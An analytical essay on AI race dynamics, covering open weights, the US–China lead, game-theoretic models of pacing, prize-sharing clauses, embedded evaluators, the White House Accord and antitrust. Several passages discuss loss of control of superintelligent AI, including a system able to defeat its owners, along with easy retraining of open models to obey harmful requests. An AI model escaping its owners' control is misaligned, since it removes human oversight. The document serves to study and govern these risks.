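Many people support open models mainly because they fear what a few companies or governments could do with closed ones. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for openness, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI, saying in 2015 that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Buterin wants protective technology to be open source partly so that people don't have to trust whoever is in charge. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's open models by arguing that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and that more people could check the models for problems.

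Open weights spread power less evenly than this suggests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte each, so few households or small charities could run it themselves. They would have to rent it from a company with a data centre, but they could choose between many such companies, and no single developer could cut them off. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within about a year.

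This independence also means that nobody can recall the weights. A company with a closed model can block dangerous requests, close a user's account or repair a safeguard for everyone at once. CBS News reports that Anthropic's control of its own systems helped it discover that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Once somebody has downloaded an open model, its developer can do none of these things. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain an open model to obey harmful requests.

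Even a limited release can become permanently public. In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama model only to approved researchers and officials, but someone leaked the weights a week later.

The danger is already real in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. If Z.ai decided that the model was too dangerous, it couldn't take back the existing copies. The attacks also confirm that public patches can help attackers, so openness about protection has limits too.

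Much of the scrutiny expected from openness is possible without public weights. Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A developer could give independent researchers deep access to a model before release, publish its safety methods and test results, and keep the weights on its own servers. That wouldn't satisfy people who fear the developer itself, because the developer could choose friendly researchers or end their access.

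Open weights would also limit a later slowdown. Even if every developer agreed to stop improving its models, anyone with enough chips could still run, modify and combine the best weights already released. A developer with closed weights can still restrict or withdraw its model when defenses lag behind.

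## Does the side that slows down lose its lead?

American companies with closed weights can choose to slow down, but Chinese developers may keep going. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Dario Amodei wants the industry to pace itself but accepts part of the objection to slowing down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

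A side that pauses for longer than its lead might waste the time. If the United States leads by 6.5 months and stops for 9 to work on alignment while China keeps going, China's system arrives 2.5 months before the American one. The American safety work may do nothing to make the Chinese system safe. People who make this objection often add that China would be less careful with the system, or would use it to entrench authoritarian rule. The objection is weaker when the time goes into vaccines or software repairs, which protect people no matter who builds the dangerous system.

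China has given little sign that it would slow down too. When Amodei called for pacing, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. It is less clear that China would be the careless side. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals. But he says most of the testing China requires covers political and social content, which has little to do with losing control of an AI system.

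### How far behind is China?

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, by Epoch AI's index of general capability. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. Among other recent estimates, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at 3 to 6 months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts it at up to 9, taking account of new American restrictions.

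Most of these figures compare public models. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts the gap at 6–7 months. It suggests adding about two months to the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models private for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The figures also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position, which is the number Sacks's objection depends on. If American companies took 6.5 months to make that progress, the United States has more time than the usual figure indicates if Chinese companies would need 10 months, and less if they would need only 4.

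### What a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another and so meets less wind. They can follow American companies in several ways:

- Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one DeepSeek experiment that Hindustan Times describes, 800,000 examples from the company's best model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.
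- Imitation of methods that the leader has already shown to work. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.
- Cheaper materials. Sellers often charge American companies a high price for new training data and practice tasks, then sell them more widely for much less a few months later.
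- Theft of secrets or model weights, and ordinary gossip between researchers.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind without this help. It starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and past progress suggests that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk adds a little for the other ways of following.

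The result matches the observed gap, but errors in the two halves of the calculation could be canceling each other out. The conversion from computing power to time is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, while IFP's figures imply about 11 months.

Researchers also disagree about how much distillation matters. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford says that Chinese models contain "real innovation" and that distillation isn't the only reason they are excellent. DeepSeek, for instance, has found ways to make models run more efficiently. If Chinese companies owe more of their position to such work than IFP thinks, an American slowdown would hold them back less.

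### Limits on computing power or automated research

ChinaTalk considers what would happen if the United States, acting alone, limited the computing power that companies use to develop AI, or their use of AI to automate AI research. It expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the lead that extra chips give. Sixteen times as many chips is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each adds 3.25 months. On that assumption, the 6.5 months that Chinese companies gain from distillation help them as much as having four times as many chips would. The table shows the lead that would remain once a cut had taken full effect. The middle column assumes that following the leader always gains 6.5 months, and the last column assumes that it always closes half of the gap.

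| Computing power American companies give up | Lead if following is worth 6.5 months | Lead if following closes half the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 0 | 3.3 months |

Gan's model gives a similar result for the same cut. Halving a company's research share, from 50% to 25%, means it reaches the end of the takeoff period about four months later. But Gan's common rule cuts that share by a factor of about 800, and the American advantage is only a factor of 16. The United States could therefore adopt a moderate limit by itself and keep its lead, but not one that strict.

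A country that banned automated research while its rival continued would lose more of its lead the longer the ban lasted. Suppose AI would make American research twice as fast and Chinese research, with weaker models, 1.5 times as fast. If only the Americans stop using AI for research for a year, they make 12 months of progress while the Chinese make 18, and a lead of 6.5 months shrinks to half a month. The Chinese would gain less if part of their progress depended on new American models.

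The same reasoning gives a rough limit on how long a complete stop could last. IFP estimates that Chinese companies would need about 13 months to pass today's American frontier with their own computing power. Copying American models could help them catch up sooner, but might not take them past that frontier. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reportedly banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason. So the lead that Amodei argues limits pacing may be closer to 13 months than to 6.5. I wouldn't rely on the full 13 months, because companies can also use a copied model to help with their own research.

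### Delayed public release

The other course is for American companies to keep developing at full speed but delay releasing new models for safety tests. Suppose they now release each model as soon as it is ready, with Chinese models 6.5 months behind, and then start holding each new model for six months. The eventual effect on the American lead depends on how much Chinese companies need new American models.

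| What happens in China | Gap to the best public American model | Gap to the best private American model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress doesn't depend on American releases | 0.5 months behind | 6.5 months behind |
| Progress falls back by three months | 3.5 months behind | 9.5 months behind |
| Progress falls back by six months | 6.5 months behind | 12.5 months behind |
| A company steals the newest private model | 6 months ahead | Level |

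In the third row, American customers and the Chinese companies that learn from new models both get those models six months late. The public gap stays the same, and the private gap almost doubles. According to ChinaTalk, delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. At first, though, the public gap would narrow, because Chinese companies could keep learning from models that are already public until they ran short of new material.

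Theft would reverse the result, and holding models back makes them more attractive to thieves, because a company that now waits a few weeks for a public model would have to wait months. The policy therefore depends on better security.

More chips would also help China. By IFP's figures, doubling Chinese computing power would gain China 3.25 months, making up about half of a six-month setback. Recent policy instead aims to limit China's access to computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals make up about a third of the computing power that China can use for its most advanced models.

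The restrictions may already be having an effect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next major model was behind schedule and might slip into 2027. But enforcement is uncertain, and the restrictions give Chinese companies more reason to use domestic chips. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips. Success would be evidence that China can train frontier models without American hardware, though the same article says China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips.

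Anthropic says its new safeguards against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, China might fall to 13 months behind. But Chinese companies that no longer learned from American models wouldn't lose much if those models came out late. The United States can therefore gain the six months by blocking distillation or by delaying releases, but it can't count on gaining twelve by doing both.

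### A longer lead doesn't always mean less danger

Delaying releases could preserve the American lead without reducing the risk that an American company loses control of its private model, which it could still use for research. Delays are more useful against misuse. In the waterworks example, where repairs take 10 months, delaying cheap copies from month 6 to month 12 would let the plants finish repairs two months before the copies arrive, as long as Chinese companies couldn't build an equivalent model sooner.

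In Gan's model, by contrast, a company makes everyone safer by giving up its own position in the race. One of three racing companies limits its research, and the other two respond as they like. The restrained company's chance of winning the prize starts at 33% and is given in the last column, calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' share | Risk if one company is restrained | Risk if the limit binds all three | Restrained company's chance of the prize |
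| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

When only one company limits itself, risk falls by just 27–30% as much as it would if the same limit bound every company. The rivals slow down a little because, with the restrained company nearly out of contention, each already has about an even chance of winning the prize, so a further head start is worth slightly less. Gan finds that when the prize is smaller, rivals may respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

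In the bottom row, the restrained company almost certainly loses, but the risk of disaster falls by 18 percentage points for everyone. A government that mainly fears losing control of AI might accept that tradeoff, while one that thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster would reject it.

Gan's figures don't transfer directly to the United States and China. The model leaves out foreign rivals, and its companies don't learn from one another, so a leader that slows down doesn't slow its followers by giving them less to copy. If ChinaTalk is right that followers learn from the leader, restraint by the leader achieves more than Gan's model suggests, though restraint by a follower doesn't have this extra effect. An American law would also bind several leading companies at once, which puts it somewhere between restraint by one company and a rule that binds every company.

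### Spending a lead on protection

Fist, Khan and colleagues also support Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead for safety. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they want to extend the American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks" and to strengthen the US position in negotiations. If automated research passes a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want faster development of technologies that help society withstand disruption.

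A company with a 6.5-month lead could, for example, spend three months testing a model before using it to build the next one, and give defenders access during those months. Its lead might shrink by less than three months if followers had less to copy, but the company would have to decide in advance that it was willing to accept the loss.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. On that view, export controls could add six months to the lead without freeing any time for safety work.

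Companies have sometimes given up part of a lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety tests and other preparation. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in 2026 instead of selling it to everyone. Both companies were ahead of their competitors at the time, although safety wasn't their only reason to wait. OpenAI's 11-day pause that autumn was much shorter, about 6% of a 6.5-month lead.

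There is less evidence that the American government would do the same. Trump refused to slow down because he wanted to keep the lead, but in January 2026 his administration approved the H200 sales to China. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the chips. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks himself pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. By IFP's figures, selling China enough chips to double its computing power would shrink the American lead as much as halving America's own computing power.

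## What can rival companies agree on?

A company that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of winning and lowers the risk only a little. Rivals could instead slow down together, or agree on something easier, such as sharing the gains from winning or letting inspectors in. Any agreement has to hold even when each company is tempted to break it.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make rivals likelier to cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four concern payoffs. Let *a* be company A's payoff if both companies are careful, *b* if only A is careful, *c* if only B is careful, and *d* if both go fast. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A should be careful when

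*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the stag hunt, where the payoffs were 4, 1, 3 and 2, A had to be more than 50% sure that B would cooperate for cooperating to be A's better choice. The table shows how much a half-point change in each payoff lowers that threshold.

| Condition | What changes for A | Trust A then needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | A has more confidence in B | 50%, but A is likelier to have it |
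| Shared upside | Being careful together pays 4.5 | 40% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone pays 1.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Going fast against a careful rival pays 2.5 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Going fast together pays 1.5 | 33% |

Trust isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by cheating even if it expects its rival to stay careful. Both companies will stay careful only if each gains at least as much when both are careful as it would by cheating on a careful rival. An agreement therefore has to raise the shared gains or reduce the gain from cheating. Repeated dealings can help, since a company that cheats today may face retaliation later.

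Customers, regulators and courts already change these payoffs in many industries. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

### Sharing the prize

Companies could make losing the race less damaging by agreeing in advance to share the winner's gains. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to give away much of any extremely large future profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong's race model.

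Suppose the winner donates a share *τ* of its prize, and every company values a donated dollar at 1 − *w* of a dollar it keeps. The winner's prize is then worth 1 − *τw* instead of 1. But the losers benefit from the donations as much as the winner does, so losing matters less. Enmity falls from *e* to

*e* × (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*),

and the leader's safety is still its lead divided by enmity.

With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 and no clause, the leader's safety and expected payoff are both 0.2. If *w* is 0.4 and the pledge is 87% of the prize, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe. Its prize is then worth only 0.65, but it no longer risks losing the prize to a disaster, so its expected payoff more than triples. The second team's payoff rises from 0 to 0.52. In this example, some clause benefits the leader as long as it values a donated dollar at more than about 17 cents.

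The clause lowers both exposure and the advantage of going fast. Bova and colleagues find that companies usually gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous, for instance because it has more competitors. But a leader so far ahead that it is already completely safe has no reason to join. Sharing the prize also appears to help. In Gan's example of three companies, the risk of disaster would fall from 75% to about 49% if they split half of the prize equally, whoever won.

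Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so that nobody loses by signing first, but this also lets a single company block it by refusing to sign. The company that wins the race might later be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings to enforce the clause. Even ordinary commercial pressure can undo such a commitment. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

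### Promising to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), makes a more drastic promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. This lowers the leader's risk of being overtaken while it works on safety.

How much one such promise helps depends on how far behind the next competitor is. Suppose that in Armstrong's model the second team is 0.2 behind the leader, the third is 0.3 behind, and enmity is 1. If the second team promises to help, the leader's safety rises only from 0.2 to 0.3, because the third team is still racing.

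The promise is also vague. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but leaves the details to later agreements. OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help, and it has a commercial reason to decide that no rival is careful enough.

### Competing to be safer

Anthropic has long favoured a "race to the top", which requires no agreement. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* summarises the argument that a safety-minded company has to compete at the frontier, where rivals can see its safety practices working and copy them.

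Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic published a policy tying safeguards to its models' capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Companies can also follow each other in weakening commitments. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause.

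If customers pay more for safe models, careful companies are at less of a disadvantage against careless ones. But most customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, any more than airline passengers can check the software that flies the plane. They need somebody trustworthy to judge for them.

### What an embedded evaluator has to see

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company, with access to models it hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh explain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* why rivals might need one. In this version of their model, a firm's new capability becomes visible only after a lag *L*, when the firm deploys it. (It starts earning profits and causing danger at the same moment.)

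A firm that has agreed to pace can therefore cheat by racing for a time *L* before its rival notices. The rival then starts racing too, but the cheat keeps its lead. With a constant hazard *λ*, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/(*k* + *β*(1 − *g*)), where *k* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*.

The first term covers the period before the rival can respond, and the second covers the period after. Pacing lasts only if cheating is worth no more than pacing, which is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). The next table uses the numbers from the earlier pacing example (*α* = 0.20, *β* = 0.10, *g* = 0.5) and a discount rate of 20% a year.

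| Yearly hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.05 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.052 | 3 months |
| 0.055 | 8 months |
| 0.06 | 17 months |
| 0.07 | 39 months |
| 0.10 or more | Any lag |

Companies often keep their best models private for a few months. In this example, that much secrecy prevents pacing only if the hazard barely justifies pacing. Automated research could make secrecy more harmful, because if every rate in the model were ten times as high, the 17 months would shrink to about seven weeks.

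Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking a company's internal research. Test scores for public models would come too late. The evaluator would need to follow the best unreleased model, the computing power going into its successor and the share of research that AI does. Rivals would also have to learn promptly if a company broke the agreement, so a confidential report to the company's own board wouldn't shorten the lag.

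Disclosure can also do harm, as it does in Armstrong's model when the leader sees a rival close behind. But the teams in that model can't use what they learn to catch and punish cheating, which is the only benefit of disclosure in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An evaluator could provide much of that benefit with less of the harm by reporting only whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace.

### From a letter to an accord

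On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) reports that the signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

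The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the signers' case as that no company or country can slow down alone, though they didn't ask for a pause. The letter may have built some trust by showing each company that senior people at its rivals shared its worries. Sam Altman of OpenAI later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company gives up little when its staff sign a letter or talk on a podcast.

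On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown and set out three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

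Altman's promise is a good example of one company matching another's safety practice. But admitting evaluators is the easiest of the three steps, because a company can do it without slowing down or waiting for a rival to act first.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and each agreed to put four layers of checks in place:

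- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

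Two months later, the companies were still setting dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then.

Askell and colleagues compare two older American self-regulation schemes. In one, nuclear plant operators inspect one another through an industry body. In the other, chemical companies follow a shared safety programme. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. The Accord is closer to the chemical scheme and seems to lack this kind of government oversight.

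### Would audits slow the race?

Gan expects the Accord to leave the race unchanged because a company that passes every audit still improves its odds of winning by arriving a month earlier. Even if the four layers became compulsory by law, each company would still choose its own speed.

Audits might make safety research more productive, but in Gan's model companies use part of that gain to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Racing companies respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%.

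That is still a worthwhile reduction, and Gan accepts that audits can lower risk. His stronger claim that audits won't slow anyone down rests partly on the assumption that companies choose a research share once and keep to it. In practice, an audit can find a problem that leads a board to stop a training run or cancel a release. OpenAI did both in 2026 after its own safety checks and incidents.

Audits could also change what executives believe. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing can't last at a hazard of 0.04 but can at 0.06. If auditors showed the companies that the hazard was really 0.06, racing together would look worse to all of them, as the shared downside condition requires. Regular meetings could build trust. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results or show them to rivals, so it may do little to expose a company that secretly speeds up.

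### Speed limits and competition law

An agreement on speed would address Gan's objection directly. He doubts that a voluntary agreement would hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because the firms in their model can retaliate. Both firms keep to the agreed pace until one breaks the agreement, and then both race forever. The threat of a permanent race sustains the agreement if the hazard is high enough and cheating is detected quickly.

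*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways developers could stop when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. Competition law might treat the four differently.

| Version | Why a company would pause | Likely problem with competition law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Small, if each company decides alone |
| Agreement | Developers have promised one another to pause | Large |
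| Shared auditor | Developers have promised to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests | Smaller if the auditor keeps their secrets apart, but still an agreement |
| Law | The government requires tests and a pause | None, because the companies agree on nothing |

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. A price war hurts companies much as a safety race does, but it benefits customers, so the law forbids companies to end it by fixing prices. A joint pause would likewise make customers wait for better models. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

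A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition would lower prices and lead to unsafe work. But that ban concerned prices, and judges might treat a limit on hazardous research differently. Gan points out that, under US law, courts judge some joint research and standard-setting by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, instead of condemning the agreement outright.

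Uncertainty about what regulators allow can be enough to discourage companies from cooperating. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The Accord's regular meetings may raise the same concern, even though the companies made no promises about speed.

Critics suspect that the leading companies want restraint because it protects them from challengers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the regulation Amodei wants would entrench Anthropic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat". Under Gan's common rule, the companies' expected joint profit is more than triple that in the race. Almost all of that gain comes from avoiding disaster, but the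 rule also preserves the companies' positions relative to one another.

How much a rule favors incumbents depends on its design. If every developer had to pay $5 million for an audit, the cost would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 50% for one that earns $10 million. A limit on the speed of AI development that applied only at the frontier wouldn't restrict the small company until it caught up. It would then benefit the incumbents by stopping that company from overtaking them.

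### Rules that bind everyone

A private agreement fails if an important developer stays outside. Suppose two of Gan's three companies cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power while the third stays at 50%. By his formulas, the risk falls to about 39% instead of 6%, and the outsider has roughly a 96% chance of winning the prize. Few companies would accept those terms. The Accord has this weakness even for safety checks, because its controls appear to apply only to the companies that signed.

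A law can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. It also requires less trust, because penalties make cheating less profitable whatever a company believes about its rivals. But the penalties would have to be very large. In Gan's model, a company that breaks the common rule gains about 2.7% of its expected final value by arriving one month early. For a company worth $1 trillion, the fine would need to be about $27 billion. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of a year's worldwide revenue, which is usually far less than 3% of the company's value. A regulator that could order a company to stop training wouldn't have to rely on fines.

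OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, the day after Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that two members of Congress from opposite parties were circulating a draft bill that same week. The order created only a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Trump has since rejected a slowdown and endorsed "self-policing", so a federal limit on the pace of AI development looks unlikely while he is president.

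Laws also have weaknesses that private agreements can avoid. Regulators know less about the models than developers do, and a badly designed rule can increase the danger. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow. Companies that already had evaluators in place could change an agreed limit in weeks, while Congress might need years. A national law also can't bind foreign companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and American companies could move some of their research abroad.

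## What can rival states agree on, and how would they check it?

Only an agreement between the American and Chinese governments could limit all the leading AI companies. Many people think such an agreement is hopeless because each government would rather win than hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues in response that the beliefs that make a government want to race should also make it afraid of racing.

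### Why racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman criticize the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. The case for such a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a country with nuclear weapons, and that rival governments understand this and act on it rationally. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and find that three dangers follow.

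The most immediate risk of a race is war. If China expected an American system to disable its nuclear deterrent, it might attack American data centres with cyberattacks or conventional missiles before the system was ready, and hope that the war stayed small. The United States could avoid an attack in three ways, but each has a problem. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide the project, but that would be hard because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. Or China might hold back because it still expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

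Loss of control also becomes more dangerous, because a system that could defeat every army could defeat its owners too. Such a system would probably have to improve very fast, since rivals would otherwise notice and catch up or interfere. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The last danger is concentrated power. The few people who controlled such a system could overpower their own country as well as foreign ones, even if the United States had raced to protect democracy. If each of the three dangers independently had a 10% chance of ruining the project, the United States would have about a 27% chance of failing even if it finished first.

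Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

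That 11% comes from invented payoffs, and another of their examples is less comforting. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. The United States therefore builds. It would hold back only if something, such as a reliable way to check on China, lowered the chance of China building it to below 10%.

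### Could one side win quickly and safely?

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a long American lead. In 2024, Dario Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority", as quoted by Katzke and Futerman. If Katzke and Futerman are right about war, a long lead would itself provoke an attack.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

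This doubt only partly supports racing. If China's leaders dismiss superintelligence, the United States can get well ahead before they react, but it also has less need to hurry. Racing makes the most sense if China will eventually understand the stakes, but too late to catch up, steal the model or attack. An American lead of six or seven months is unlikely to be long enough for that unless progress becomes extremely fast, and AI would be hardest to control then.

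Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma rests on a weaker premise, that governments care above all about survival and value winning only as a way to remove a threat. A government that also wants to dominate may be in a prisoner's dilemma instead, and Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" sounds more like that kind of government. The trust dilemma argument also doesn't apply to most ordinary competition, because a country can want better AI for its factories and army without expecting to disarm anyone.

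### When stopping is in a country's own interest

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must be before a selfish country prefers to pause. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A country that pauses can still win, and its system is then completely safe.

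A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A loss of control costs both countries *C*. If a country has a chance *P* of winning, a safety level *s* and a rival with a safety level *t*, its expected payoff is

*P* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*) × [*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*].

Suppose the countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so *W* = 1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. At the lowest technological uncertainty the paper plots, a country that races alone wins 82% of the time. The table gives one country's payoff.

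| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When the cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 4, they are in a stag hunt, and each should pause if it thinks the other is more than 31% likely to pause. When the cost is 10, pausing is better whatever the other does.

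Racing against a paused rival is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), while joining the pause is worth 0.5. A joint pause can therefore last if *C* is at least about 1.6. Both conditions are easier to meet when the loser keeps some of the benefits or when racing adds less to the chance of winning.

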